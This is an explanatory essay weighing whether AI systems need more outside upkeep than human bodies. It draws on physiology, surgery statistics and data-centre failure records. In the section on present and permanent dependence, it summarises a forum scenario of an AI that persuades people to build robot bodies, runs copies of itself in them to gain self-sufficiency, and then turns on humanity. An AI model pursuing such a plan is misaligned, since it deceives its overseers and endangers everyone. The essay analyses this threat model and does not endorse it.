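# Does an AI Need More Upkeep to Survive than a Human Body? Maintenance, Supply Chains and Collectives of AIs

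## The claim that an AI cannot keep itself alive, and the reply that people cannot either

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that computes with them. The file does nothing until a computer runs it. The largest models run in data centres, buildings full of specialised servers that use a lot of grid electricity and need cooling, spare parts and staff. People run the power stations, repair crews and chip factories that the data centres depend on.

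Some writers make the dependence claim, that AI systems could not endanger humanity for long because an AI that destroyed or disabled people would cut off its own support. The usual answer, the parity reply, is that people also depend on outside support, since hardly anyone grows their own food or performs their own surgery. Both arguments appear mainly in essays and forum threads, which seldom spell out the steps. When the steps are spelled out, the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Almost everyone grants that today's AI depends on people. The open questions are how long an AI would last without them, whether it could recover, and whether the dependence is permanent.

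### What the AI eats for breakfast

Blair Fix, a crowdfunded scientist, argued on his blog Economics from the Top Down in 2023 that an AI cannot keep itself alive. He was writing after open letters from technology leaders had ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He argues that evolution selects for competence, meaning the ability to survive and reproduce, rather than for intelligence itself. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". Bacteria, for example, live in extreme environments without understanding biochemistry, and birds fly without a theory of aerodynamics.

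Fix then asks, "what does the AI eat for breakfast?" A human breakfast depends on a long supply chain that grows the food and brings it to the table, and on cells that turn the food into energy and new tissue. Billions of years of evolution have refined the cells' machinery, and the eater doesn't need to understand it. Machines have no counterpart to either the supply chain or the cells. People design their metabolism, which Fix calls brittle, and supply their energy. If humans stopped repairing the server farm behind ChatGPT and cut its power, he estimates that ChatGPT's intelligence would last "a few seconds at best".

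His argument can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI exists only while some physical machinery stores it or runs it.
2. That machinery needs energy and repair, and sooner or later it needs replacement.
3. People provide these things, and the machinery cannot provide them for itself.
4. Machines will not gain that ability within any period that matters.
5. Therefore an AI that lost its human support would soon cease to exist.

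The statements about the present are hard to dispute. The prediction that machines will not learn to support themselves carries most of the weight, and Fix's grounds for it are weaker. He asks where the robots with self-repairing circuits are, or the robots that forage for energy, and answers that nobody knows how to build them. He also bets that machines could match living things at survival only by evolving, starting from an artificial cell and continuing for perhaps a billion years. That bet assumes that a machine has to maintain itself the way a cell does, from within. A factory does not heal, yet it can run for decades because somebody replaces the worn parts. If robots did the replacing, and other robots made the parts, no artificial cell would be necessary. Fix allows that machines might learn to sustain themselves and calls the scale of the problem immense, which is a fair point about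 difficulty and falls short of an argument that it cannot happen. (He goes on to infer that the existential risk from AI is zero, a further step that needs premises of its own.)

*The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many members take AI catastrophe seriously, adds that an AI would have a motive to keep people alive. It appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. An AI that wants to learn and grow has to survive first. The post argues that exterminating humanity would stop the electricity and so amount to "mass suicide", which only a suicidal AI would attempt. *Instrumental convergence and human extinction*, another forum text, describes the same "symbiotic relationships" and suggests that a superhuman AI aware of them might even act to prevent nuclear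 proliferation. Both texts assume that the AI knows it depends on people and plans accordingly. Their reasoning would not apply to an AI that misjudged its own position or did not care about its own survival.

### Farms, pharmacies and surgeons

The parity reply takes the same form:

1. A human body lives only while it gets air, water and food, and from time to time it needs medicine or surgery.
2. Few people could supply all of this for themselves. Farms, pharmacies and surgeons do it for them.
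3. People nevertheless live for decades, and some of them are dangerous to others.
4. Therefore a need for outside upkeep does not by itself make something short-lived or harmless.

Fix's essay already contains half of this reply. His breakfast example opens with the supply chain that feeds the human, and he asks who grew the food. But the difference he describes is in the metabolism, so pointing out that people depend on farms does not address it.

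The most extreme human example comes from the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb. In "Are Humans Fundamentally Different from AI?", an essay published on Medium on 26 January 2024, he wrote that AI systems "can convince people to maintain their power supply", just as the physicist Stephen Hawking lived out a normal lifespan without control of his muscles. Loeb calls this condition the "Hawking limit" and sees no fundamental difference between humans and intelligent machines in this respect. The passage is taken from Mind Matters' *When a Brilliant Man Has a Very Confused Perspective*, in which Denyse O'Leary quotes it and objects that Loeb seems to value his late colleague no more highly than a machine. Her objection is about human worth, as was most of the original exchange. Two days earlier, Loeb had written that unplugging an AI more complex than the human brain is similar to killing a person.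 He was not discussing takeover, but his example still bears on upkeep.

Hawking developed motor neurone disease (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that carry signals to the voluntary muscles, in his early twenties. Dobson (2002), in *An exceptional man*, gave the average survival after diagnosis as 14 months and noted that most patients die within five years. Hawking had by then lived with the disease for almost 40 years, and according to Symmetry's *Approaching disability like a scientist*, he had lived with it for more than 50 when he died in 2018. He said in a public speech that without treatment from Britain's National Health Service "I would not have survived". The ALS researcher Steve Perrin told WBUR (2018) that Hawking had care around the clock for most of his life, which many patients lack, and that such care helps to get ahead of infections. Care was probably not the whole explanation.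 Perrin called Hawking an outlier whom nobody can account for, and the neurologist Nigel Leigh told Dobson that younger patients survive strikingly longer.

Hawking's life supports Loeb's argument. He had almost no physical strength, yet a whole organisation of people supported him for half a century. A Physics World review of Hélène Mialet's book on Hawking reports that she interviewed his nurses, assistants and students and calls them his "extended body". They kept him alive because they chose to or because they were paid, and an AI that people find useful or persuasive could keep its electricity in the same way.

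But if the nurses had all stopped coming and there had been nobody left to persuade, Hawking could not have replaced them. His life shows that extreme dependence can last as long as the support does. It gives no reason to think that the dependent party would survive losing its supporters, which is the situation the dependence claim is about.

One patient and one AI may be alike in needing others, but the likeness does not extend to humans and AIs as groups. Hawking's carers were people, and people as a group feed, heal and raise one another. An AI's carers today are mostly not AIs, so the world's AI systems still need outside maintenance, which humankind as a whole does not. *The AI apocalypse myth* relies on this difference when it concedes that humans depend on plants and animals but insists that they "can exist just fine without AIs".

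### A present need and a permanent one

The replies under the LessWrong post mostly address the words "for the present". One commenter says the argument makes a general mistake, which is to infer that whatever currently supports a system is necessary to it. Another points out that Uber needed human drivers to make money but still tried to develop driverless cars. A third describes how an AI might stop needing people. It persuades them to build a general-purpose robot body, then uses copies of itself to operate such bodies, which do maintenance, generate power and build a factory to make more bodies. The AI turns on humanity only when it can manage alone. In this scenario, the AI's dependence on people delays the attack but doesn't remove the reason for it.

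The post's author concedes that AIs will eventually no longer need humans. He maintains that this will take much longer than advances in software because robotics deals with slow machinery, and he notes that the "lights out" factories which run without workers are all highly controlled environments. A commenter replies that even if an automated supply chain took 30 years to build, people would no longer be needed afterwards, and asks what happens then. The author responds with a different defence, that a more intelligent being would also be more compassionate. His original claim is now only about how long AIs will depend on humans. One participant likewise says that the post has a valid argument against near-total extinction in the short to medium term, but none against the wider range of bad outcomes.

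### Complexity and fragility

People also depend on outside upkeep to survive, so an AI's dependence on it does not show that the AI will soon perish. Nor does it follow that the two kinds of dependence are equally dangerous. A diver breathing through a hose from the surface and a hiker carrying a week's food both depend on supplies, but the diver would die much sooner if the supply failed.

Complexity is the number of different parts, skills and suppliers that upkeep requires, and how they connect. Fragility is how likely, how soon and how irreversibly a system fails when it loses something it needs. Either can occur without the other, though writers on both sides often conflate them. A large city's food supply is complex, with thousands of farms, hauliers and shops, but when one shop closes, its customers can walk to the next. A wine glass has one part and needs no suppliers, yet dropping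 it once on a stone floor destroys it.

Extra parts make a machine more likely to fail when every part is essential, and less likely to fail when one can stand in for another. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 parts, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting the year, and the parts fail independently. If the machine stops whenever any part fails, its chance of getting through the year is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Now suppose it needs only one of two suppliers, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they also fail independently, both fail in only 1 per cent of cases. That calculation would not hold if a war or a flood could strike both suppliers at once.

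Four things decide how dangerous a dependence is. The easiest to measure is buffer time, which is how long a system keeps working after an input stops. For an input drawn from a stock, it equals the stock divided by the rate of use, so a generator with 1,000 litres of fuel that burns 50 litres an hour has a buffer of 20 hours. Each input has its own buffer. A person lasts minutes without air, days without water and weeks without food. If every input stops at once, the system lasts only as long as its shortest buffer. Self-repair, as when skin closes over a cut, reduces how often the system needs help. Spare capacity lets it keep working after losing a part, as a person can with one kidney. The ability to rebuild matters once the buffers have run out, because a shop can reopen after closing for a month but a person cannot be revived after a month without water.

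Engineers also measure the failure rate, which is the number of failures per unit of working time among similar items. If 1,000 disks run for a year and 20 fail, the rate is 2 per cent a year. Mean time between failures is the total working time divided by the number of failures, or 50 years for these disks. This figure is not a lifespan, since thirty-year-olds die at a rate of very roughly one in a thousand a year, which gives a mean of a thousand years, and none of them will live that long. Both figures normally come from items in ordinary use, with their power or food supply intact, so they do not measure buffer time.

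### What counts as a single AI

Fix's estimate of a few seconds combines the effects of losing power and ending repairs, which happen at different speeds. Cutting the power can stop a computation almost at once, unless backup power takes over. Ending repairs takes longer to have an effect, because most of the machines in a building will still be working the next morning. The estimate also doesn't specify what has ended, and "the AI" can refer to at least five things.

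| What "the AI" refers to | What ends it | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, the stored numbers of a trained model | Loss of every stored copy | Training a model again |
| An instance, one running copy of the model | A crash, a power cut or an operator's command | Starting another instance from the weights |
| A server, one computer that runs instances | A failed part | A repairer with a spare |
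| A robot that an instance controls | A flat battery or a broken joint | A charger or a workshop |
| A data centre | Long loss of power, cooling or staff | Renewed supplies, or reconstruction |

A power cut that stops every instance in a building may leave the weights intact on its disks, ready to use when power returns. Mind Matters reports that the Harvard astronomer Doug Finkbeiner made a similar point against Loeb, arguing that an AI system's information can be stored elsewhere, so unplugging it does not really kill it. Loeb replied that the same would be possible for humans "if we only understood biology better". He may be right, but nobody can do it now, and this remains a large difference between humans and AIs because a person is lost when their body fails for good.

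Weights on a disk in an unpowered building, however, cannot act or repair anything, and a person or machine has to start them again. An instance can therefore be very fragile while the model behind it is hard to destroy, so the correct answer to how long "an AI" would survive without people may be seconds or years, depending on whether the question is about the instance or the model. An instance is best compared with one person, and the whole stock of AI systems and their industry with the human population. Fix compares a server farm with life in general, and Loeb compares AI systems with one exceptionally well-cared-for patient, which partly explains why they reach opposite conclusions.

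## What a human body repairs itself and what it needs from outside

An adult who eats about 2,100 kilocalories a day runs on roughly 100 watts, as much power as an old-fashioned light bulb. (That is 8.8 million joules divided by the 86,400 seconds in a day.) Food also supplies the material from which the body replaces its own worn parts. Besides food, a person needs oxygen, water, warmth, and small amounts of vitamins and minerals, most of which the body cannot make. It keeps some reserve of each, and the reserves run out at very different speeds. For a healthy adult who loses one input completely and keeps the others, the buffer times are roughly these:

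| Input | Reserve in the body | Buffer time |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | About 1.5 litres in the lungs and blood | Minutes |
| Warmth | Body heat, and the heat that muscles produce | An hour or so in near-freezing water, much longer in cold air with clothing |
| Water | No separate store | About three days, or up to a week in cool conditions |
| Food energy | Mainly fat, then muscle | One to two months |
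| Vitamin C | About 1.5 grams | One to three months before scurvy appears |
| Vitamin B12 | A few milligrams, mostly in the liver | Years |

The body's food reserve is mostly fat. A 70-kilogram adult might carry 12 kilograms of it. At 9,000 kilocalories per kilogram, that is 108,000 kilocalories, enough for 54 days at 2,000 a day. This estimate is rough, because a starving body burns less energy, also breaks down muscle, and cannot use the last of its fat. But it falls within the range seen in the 1981 Irish hunger strike, when ten men who refused food but drank water died after 46 to 73 days.

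The body loses about 3 per cent of its remaining vitamin C each day. Signs of scurvy appear when the store has fallen from about 1,500 milligrams to about 300. At that rate, this takes ln(5)/0.03 days, or a little under eight weeks.

Oxygen has the shortest buffer time in the table but causes the least trouble, because air is everywhere and few people other than divers need it delivered.

### Repair from the inside

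The body repairs its own DNA, the molecule that holds the instructions for building its proteins. Ordinary chemical reactions damage the DNA in each cell tens of thousands of times a day. Most of this damage affects only one of the molecule's two strands. Each chemical letter on one strand pairs with a particular letter on the other, so the cell can use the intact strand to restore the damaged one. In the most common type of repair, one enzyme cuts out the damaged letter, a second opens the strand at the gap, a third inserts the letter that matches the opposite strand, and a fourth seals the join. Breaks through both strands are harder to repair. A cell that has just copied its DNA can use the second copy as a guide, but otherwise it may join the loose ends and lose a few letters. Some errors remain, and they can lead to cancer as they accumulate.

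Proteins wear out too. The cell attaches a small marker protein to a damaged one, and a structure called the proteasome cuts the damaged protein into pieces. The cell then reuses the material to build new proteins. An adult makes some 200 to 300 grams of protein a day but eats well under half of that, so most of the material comes from recycling.

The body also replaces whole cells, most of them blood cells. *The Red Blood Cell–Liver Axis*, a 2026 review, calculates that an adult makes about 200 billion red cells every day, based on 5 litres of blood, about 5 trillion red cells per litre and a red cell lifespan of about 120 days. According to *The “telomereless” erythrocytes and telomere‐length dependent erythropoiesis*, red cells make up 65 per cent of all the cells replaced each day, and neutrophils, the white cells that attack bacteria, make up another 18 per cent.

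Other tissues renew themselves at widely different rates. The stomach lining renews itself about every five and a half days, and the skin of an adult between 20 and 50 about every 35 days, according to the figures that *A comparison of epigenetic mitotic-like clocks for cancer risk prediction* uses to estimate how often stem cells divide. *Incomplete Healing as a Cause of Aging* reports that fat replaces about 10 per cent of its cells a year and skeletal muscle 6.6 per cent.

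Healing a wound involves several of these processes at once. When a knife cuts the skin, the damaged blood vessels narrow, and platelets, small cell fragments in the blood, stick to the edges and to one another. Within minutes a protein called fibrin forms a mesh that holds the clot together. Over the next few days neutrophils and then macrophages, another type of white cell, kill bacteria and clear dead tissue. Cells called fibroblasts then fill the gap with collagen, the fibre that gives skin its strength, while new blood vessels grow into the gap and skin cells spread across it from the edges. For a year or more after that, the body replaces this first, disorderly collagen with stronger fibres. The scar regains at most about 80 per cent of the original skin's strength.

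All of this repair depends on the inputs in the table. The body makes its own replacement parts, such as platelets and fibroblasts, from food, so no one has to manufacture or deliver them. But losing an input can stop the repairs. For example, fibroblasts need vitamin C to make sound collagen, so in people with scurvy, wounds do not heal properly and old scars can reopen.

### What does not grow back

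Some parts of the body barely renew themselves. The cells that make tooth enamel die before the tooth comes through the gum. Saliva can harden enamel that has begun to lose minerals, but it cannot fill a hole. Cartilage, the smooth tissue that covers the ends of bones in a joint, heals poorly because it has few cells and no blood vessels to bring in more. Heart muscle renews at most about 1 per cent of its cells a year, far too slowly to repair the damage from a heart attack, so the body patches it with scar tissue that cannot contract.

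Most neurons, the brain's signalling cells, last as long as the person does. *There are only four basic modes of cell death* groups neurons with heart muscle cells as types that lose the ability to replicate after a certain age. *The Lifespan and Turnover of Microglia in the Human Brain* found that the adult cortex does replace its resident immune cells, at a rate of about 28 per cent a year. It dated the cells by the amount of radioactive carbon in their DNA, which works because the level in the atmosphere has changed from year to year. The brain can therefore renew the cells that defend and clean it while it slowly loses neurons that it cannot replace.

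Unrepaired damage accumulates, and the risk of death rises with it. In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed that over much of adult life the death rate grows exponentially with age, a result whose history Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, recounts. Gompertz's law says that the death rate at age t is

m(t) = α e^(βt)

where α sets the level and β sets how fast the rate climbs. For American men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* estimates α at about 0.000058 and β at about 0.085 a year, with a good fit from the age of 40. At 40 the formula gives 0.000058 × e^3.4, or about 0.17 per cent a year. At 80 it gives 0.000058 × e^6.8, or about 5.2 per cent, which is 30 times as high. The rate doubles every ln(2)/0.085 years, or about every eight years.

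If people kept a young adult's death rate throughout life, many would live for centuries. Nobody does, because the body declines with age and the death rate climbs.

Kirkwood notes that researchers no longer consider the law fundamental, because other species and very old people show different patterns. Recorded death rates after about age 80 climb more slowly than the formula predicts, although according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, mistakes in the records make late-life mortality look too low.

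It is also unclear why the rise is exponential. *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* derives it from a mathematical model of an organism with interdependent parts. If the model is right, complexity is one cause of the body's growing fragility, because a failing part puts others at risk. But other theories produce nearly the same curve, so fitting the curve is not enough to show that this explanation is correct.

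### Food, medicine and surgery

People need food, medicine and surgery in different ways, though the parity reply groups all three as outside upkeep. Everyone needs food constantly. In rich countries it arrives through a long supply chain, but a group of people with suitable land, water and skills can find or grow enough within walking distance. The anthropologists Gurven and Kaplan (2007) point out in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* that farming is only about 10,000 years old, whereas the genus Homo has existed for about 2 million years and has lived by hunting and gathering for most of them. Foraging could not feed today's cities, so this history shows what a body needs, not how everyone would eat after an industrial collapse. Individuals are not self-sufficient either, since children depend on their parents for many years and an injured adult has to eat what someone else brings home.

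Most people need medicine only occasionally. A healthy thirty-year-old may go for years without any, and someone who stops taking blood pressure tablets runs a greater risk of a stroke, perhaps years later, but faces no fixed deadline. Other patients need treatment as constantly as they need food. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up sugar. Without injections, acids can build up in their blood within a day or two, and death follows in days or weeks. People whose kidneys have failed commonly spend about four hours on a dialysis machine three times a week, and most of those who stop die within a week or two. These patients have a shorter buffer time for treatment than for food. They also depend on products that a village could not improvise, such as purified insulin and sterile filters, so their position is close to what the dependence claim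 describes for AI. Stephen Hawking, who had nurses around the clock, was in a similar position.

Two estimates attribute about a third of deaths worldwide to conditions that need surgical care. *Global Surgery 2030* (Meara, Leather and colleagues, 2015), the report of the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery, put these deaths at 16.9 million in 2010, or 32.9 per cent of all deaths. *Global burden of emergency and operative conditions* (Wimmer, Sarabu and colleagues, 2025) attributes 17.6 million deaths in 2019 to such conditions, or about 32 per cent by its rates. It also attributes to them 620 million disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to early death or disability), about 26 per cent of the total.

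But these are deaths from conditions that surgeons may treat, and surgery could prevent far fewer. Wimmer and colleagues asked 12 clinicians to pick out the causes of death and disability in a global database that may require a surgically trained provider. The clinicians picked 88 of the 272 conditions. The total includes every death from a cycling accident, for example, whether or not an operation could have helped, and the team did not estimate how many of the deaths were avoidable. The death rate from these conditions is almost twice as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones (306 against 157 per 100,000 people), although rich countries have far more surgeons. The most likely reason is that their populations are older and get more cancer and other diseases of old age.

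Mock, Donkor and colleagues (2015), in *Essential surgery*, come closer to measuring what surgery can do. They chose 44 basic procedures, including caesarean section, appendix removal and the repair of broken bones. The conditions these procedures treat kill 4.7 million people a year in low- and middle-income countries, about 10 per cent of all deaths there. Making the procedures available to everyone would prevent about 1.5 million of those deaths, or 3.3 per cent of all deaths in those countries. That figure understates how much people rely on surgery, because it leaves out cancer and vascular operations and everyone whom surgeons already save. Mock and colleagues also cite a survey in Sierra Leone in which timely surgery might have prevented a quarter of deaths. The share of deaths that surgery prevents or could prevent is therefore uncertain, but it is well above zero even in young populations.

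People also need surgery far less often than food. Surgeons carry out about one procedure a year for every ten people in high-income countries, according to Meara and colleagues, so a person who lives to 80 would have eight on average. Many of these, such as cataract removal, improve life without saving it. Only 6 per cent of the world's 313 million annual procedures take place in the poorest countries, where more than a third of its people live. That is fewer than one operation a year for every 120 people, yet the populations of many of those countries have grown fast. At least 160 million patients a year cannot get the surgery they need, according to the University of Birmingham's *Millions denied life-saving surgery as global targets missed*, which announced a Lancet study in July 2025. Lack of surgery kills and disables many people, but a population can continue with very little of it.

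Even essential surgery depends on self-repair, and few operations would succeed on a body that could no longer heal. A surgeon who sets a broken leg or stitches a wound holds the pieces in place while the patient's own cells join them.

### Survival without modern medicine

Hunter-gatherers provide a direct test of how long people live when they have to manage without hospitals. Gurven and Kaplan looked for every surviving group with sufficiently good records and found five, the Hadza, Ache, Hiwi, !Kung and Agta. These people had little or no exposure to modern medicine and ate little or no farmed or bought food. For comparison, the study included groups that combine foraging with small-scale farming, foragers who had recently taken up farming or gained access to medicines and markets, and Sweden in the 1750s. Gurven and Kaplan worked from actual deaths, which researchers had recorded over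 time or reconstructed through interviews, and did not infer death rates from a census. They then fitted a curve to the death rate h at each age x:

h(x) = a₁e^(−b₁x) + a₂ + a₃e^(b₃x)

The first term is the danger of early childhood, which falls as a child grows. The second is a constant risk from the surroundings, and the third is Gompertz's law.

On average, 57 per cent of the hunter-gatherers' children lived to 15. Of those, 64 per cent reached 45, which implies a death rate of about 1.5 per cent a year between those ages. People who reached 45 could expect to live roughly another 21 years. Across the foraging and farming groups with the best data, the most common age at death for people who lived past 15 was about 72, with a range from 68 to 78. Only 18 to 35 per cent of these people, depending on the group, died at or after their group's most common age. Life expectancy at birth was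 21 to 37 years, mainly because so many children died.

Infants in the hunter-gatherer groups died at more than 30 times the rate of infants in the United States in 2002, and young children at more than 100 times. The gap narrowed to about fivefold at age 50 and threefold at 70. The most common adult age at death in the United States was 85, about 13 years later than in the traditional groups. But adult death rates in those groups doubled every seven to ten years, close to the eight years for American men today. Modern life has lowered the risk of death at every age, most of all in childhood, but it seems to have done little to slow the rise in that risk with age.

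Medicine explains only part of the difference. Clean water, steadier food and less violence also matter. When the Ache of Paraguay settled down, their death rates in late childhood and adulthood fell to between a quarter and a third of the earlier level. Gurven and Kaplan attribute this largely to fewer killings and forest accidents, and partly to medical care. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who farm and forage, survival improved more for adults than for infants between 1990 and 2002. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* suggests that adults were better able to seek out treatment and survive it.

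The evidence is limited because the groups are small, researchers often had to estimate people's ages, and contact with outsiders had brought new diseases to some groups. Survival also varies among foragers. *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* reports a life expectancy at birth of 27.6 years for Raute women and 21.1 for Raute men, with a sharper loss of adults before about age 45 than in the other groups it considers. Still, these records give no sign that an ordinary adult dies soon after losing access to a clinic.

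For an average adult, then, the parity reply holds for food, since anyone who stops eating will die within a couple of months. But other people can supply food locally and without industry. The reply holds more weakly for medicine and surgery. An adult without them faces a death rate several times higher but may still live for decades. Only some patients, such as those on insulin or dialysis, need medical care to survive the month.

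## What keeps an AI running in a data centre

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the chips that do most of the computing in today's AI systems. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 of them at once, each running at up to 700 watts, according to its report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At 700 watts, one chip uses seven times as much power as a human body. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which a cooling system has to remove as fast as the chip produces it. A running model also needs network links, spare parts and staff.

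### Power, cooling and the other inputs

Typical buffer times for a large data centre are roughly these, though sites differ widely:

| Input | What covers a loss | Buffer time |
|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Batteries, then diesel generators | 5 to 15 minutes on batteries, one to three days on stored fuel |
| Cooling | Heat that the air, water and metal can absorb | Seconds to minutes |
| Links between servers | Spare links, if there are any | Seconds to minutes for a job that spans many servers |
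| Link to the outside | A second line | None for distant users, but computing inside can continue |
| Spare parts | Standby servers and parts on the shelf | Weeks to months |
| Staff | Automation and spare capacity | Days to months |

When the grid fails, the batteries take over at once and run the site until the generators start, which usually takes less than a minute. A generator burns about a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a site that draws 20 megawatts burns about 5,000 litres an hour and has to store 240,000 litres to run for two days. After that it depends on tanker deliveries. Some AI sites have less backup than this, because a training job can stop and resume later.

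Backup equipment also needs upkeep. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) lists replacing batteries and generators as an ordinary preventive maintenance task. It also cites an estimate that regular maintenance can prevent 30 to 40 per cent of the stoppages that infrastructure hardware causes.

A data centre can overheat within minutes if its cooling stops. Suppose a hall holds 1,000 cubic metres of air and servers that give off one megawatt of heat. The air weighs about 1,200 kilograms, and it takes about one kilojoule to warm a kilogram of air by one degree. If the air absorbed all the heat, it would warm by about 0.8°C a second and go from 25°C to 45°C in about 24 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) gives 45°C as the safety limit for air entering a server in its test rig. In a real hall,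 the metal and walls absorb much of the heat, so the warming takes minutes. Liquid-cooled chips can have less time, because only a little coolant touches each chip and it heats up quickly once the pumps stop.

Some racks have little margin even when the cooling works. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that a rack can look stable by the usual measures and still be so close to its limit that a small burst of work pushes it over. Unlike a human body, which can't safely shut down when it overheats, a GPU slows down as it gets hot and switches off if that doesn't help, so a cooling failure normally stops the computation before it ruins the hardware.

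Records from a working system give some idea of which inputs fail in practice. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. The whole system went down eight times. Three of these outages were caused by networks, two by file systems, two by maintenance, and one by a tornado that disturbed the power supply. GPUs failed often, but no GPU failure brought down the whole system.

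How long a data centre can run without new parts or staff depends on how many spares it keeps. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 60 servers with 480 GPUs, with four more servers in reserve, in which hardware problems occurred almost every week. If each problem had permanently disabled a server and nobody had repaired any, the reserve would have lasted about a month. This assumption is pessimistic, since a restart clears many faults. With spares like these, a data centre can appear to run normally for a while after losing its technicians.

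### One fault, from detection to repair

Training a large model takes weeks, and the GPUs have to exchange results every few seconds. In the usual setup, one failed GPU stops them all. To avoid starting over, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else it needs to resume training.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, handles such a failure. Monitoring software checks each server every few seconds. If a GPU disappears or a disk fails, a controller program immediately stops the job and removes the server from it. After a network alarm, the controller typically acts only if a second alarm follows within five minutes, because many network faults clear up on their own.

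If the cause of a fault is unclear, the software tests the GPUs, then the connections inside each server and then those between neighbouring servers. If every test passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job crashes again, it goes back to an earlier version of the engineers' code, in case a recent change caused the crash. As a last resort, it reruns the job on different groups of servers and looks for the one server that the failing groups share.

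ByteDance keeps tested servers on standby in a low-power state, and when a server breaks, one of them wakes up and replaces it in the job. The GPUs then reconnect, load the last checkpoint and redo the work that came after it. The model is then training again, although the broken server has not yet been fixed.

The physical repair starts with a ticket, an automatic message to a technician about what to fix and where. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's routine for a failed network link. The technician first pulls out the transceiver, the plug-in part that converts electrical signals to light, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in. This works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the optical cable, where a speck of dirt can block the signal. If cleaning doesn't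 work, the technician replaces the transceiver or the cable, and finally the network card or switch. Most physical repairs take days, and urgent ones take hours.

| Step | Who does it | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Software | About a minute if there is a clear error message |
| Find the faulty server | Mostly software | 2 to 15 minutes, but hours for obscure faults |
| Bring in a standby server | Software | Up to about 5 minutes |
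| Reconnect and load the checkpoint | Software | Several minutes in the largest jobs |
| Reset or restart the faulty server | Software or an operator | Minutes to a day or more |
| Reseat, clean or replace the part | A technician | Hours to days |

People also do some of the diagnosis. One of ByteDance's jobs froze without an error message, and engineers needed more than an hour and a half to find the cause. In another case, a GPU miscalculated without reporting a fault, and identifying the server took over eight hours of testing. More than a tenth of the company's incidents gave no clear sign of what had gone wrong.

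Smaller organisations automate less. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of language models whose developers had to resubmit the training job by hand after every error. On Delta, operators clear some GPU faults by restarting the whole server, after waiting for other users' work on it to finish. One such recovery took 23 hours.

A model that answers users' questions is easier to restart than one in training, because it has no training progress to recover. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a failed instance can be running again in under 60 seconds, since it only has to reload the weights. That assumes a working server and an intact copy of the weights.

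A little repair also happens inside the chips. GPU memory stores extra check bits that let it correct a single wrong bit, much as a cell uses the intact strand of its DNA to restore the damaged one. If two bits are wrong at once, the GPU can swap the faulty row of memory for a spare. Cui and colleagues found that on Delta this swap, along with a fallback that blocks off the bad address, kept the GPU usable after about 71 per cent of double-bit errors, though they recorded only 32 such errors. Unlike a body, which makes new cells out of food, a GPU cannot add to the fixed number of spare rows it was built with.

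### How often the hardware fails

Meta's Llama 3 report, the best-known source on failures in AI training, covers 54 days of training in 2024, during which the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update software, and the other 419 were unexpected. The report attributes about 78 per cent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. By the counts in its table, GPUs and their memory caused 268 of them, or 64 per cent. The report gives this share as 58.7 per cent because the table wrongly lists 148 faulty-GPU cases as 30.1 per cent of 419, when they are 35 per cent.

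The same record gives very different impressions of the hardware depending on the unit:

- The whole job ran for 54 × 24 = 1,296 hours and stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every 3.1 hours.
- The 16,384 GPUs together worked for 16,384 × 54/365 = 2,424 GPU-years. Dividing 419 by 2,424 gives 0.17 interruptions per GPU per year.
- Meta's servers hold eight GPUs each. At the same rate, one server would have 1.4 interruptions a year, or one every eight or nine months.

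(Wan and colleagues give 2.78 hours for the whole job and call the events hardware failures. That figure matches all 466 stops, including the planned ones.)

The job stopped so often because of its size. If n GPUs fail independently, each at a rate r, and any one failure stops the job, the job stops at a rate n × r. By this formula, a single server from the Llama 3 cluster would have had an 89 per cent chance of running for a month without an interruption, while all 2,048 servers together had less than one chance in 2,000 of getting through a day. A training job is an extreme case of a system in which every part is essential. A model in use needs far fewer machines, often one server or a handful, and when one instance stops, the others keep running. The chips may also fail at a different rate than in training because the load on them is different.

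Software restarted the job from a checkpoint after nearly all of the 419 interruptions, and Meta's engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. The job spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training, even though it was interrupted about every three hours. A person probably wouldn't survive their heart stopping that often. The three interventions were on the training job alone and don't include technicians' visits to the failed servers, and the report doesn't include the number of parts Meta replaced.

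More recent data from Meta suggest somewhat better reliability. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with a calculated 3.8 for Llama 3. At the newer rate, a single server would run for 14 months between interruptions on average. If these servers also hold eight GPUs each, the rate is about 0.10 interruptions per GPU per year. Faulty GPU computation, once the leading cause, accounted for 7 per cent of interruptions after Meta fixed specific defects and removed suspect machines more aggressively. Memory faults were now the leading cause, at 23 per cent, and cooling caused 2 of the 678 interruptions.

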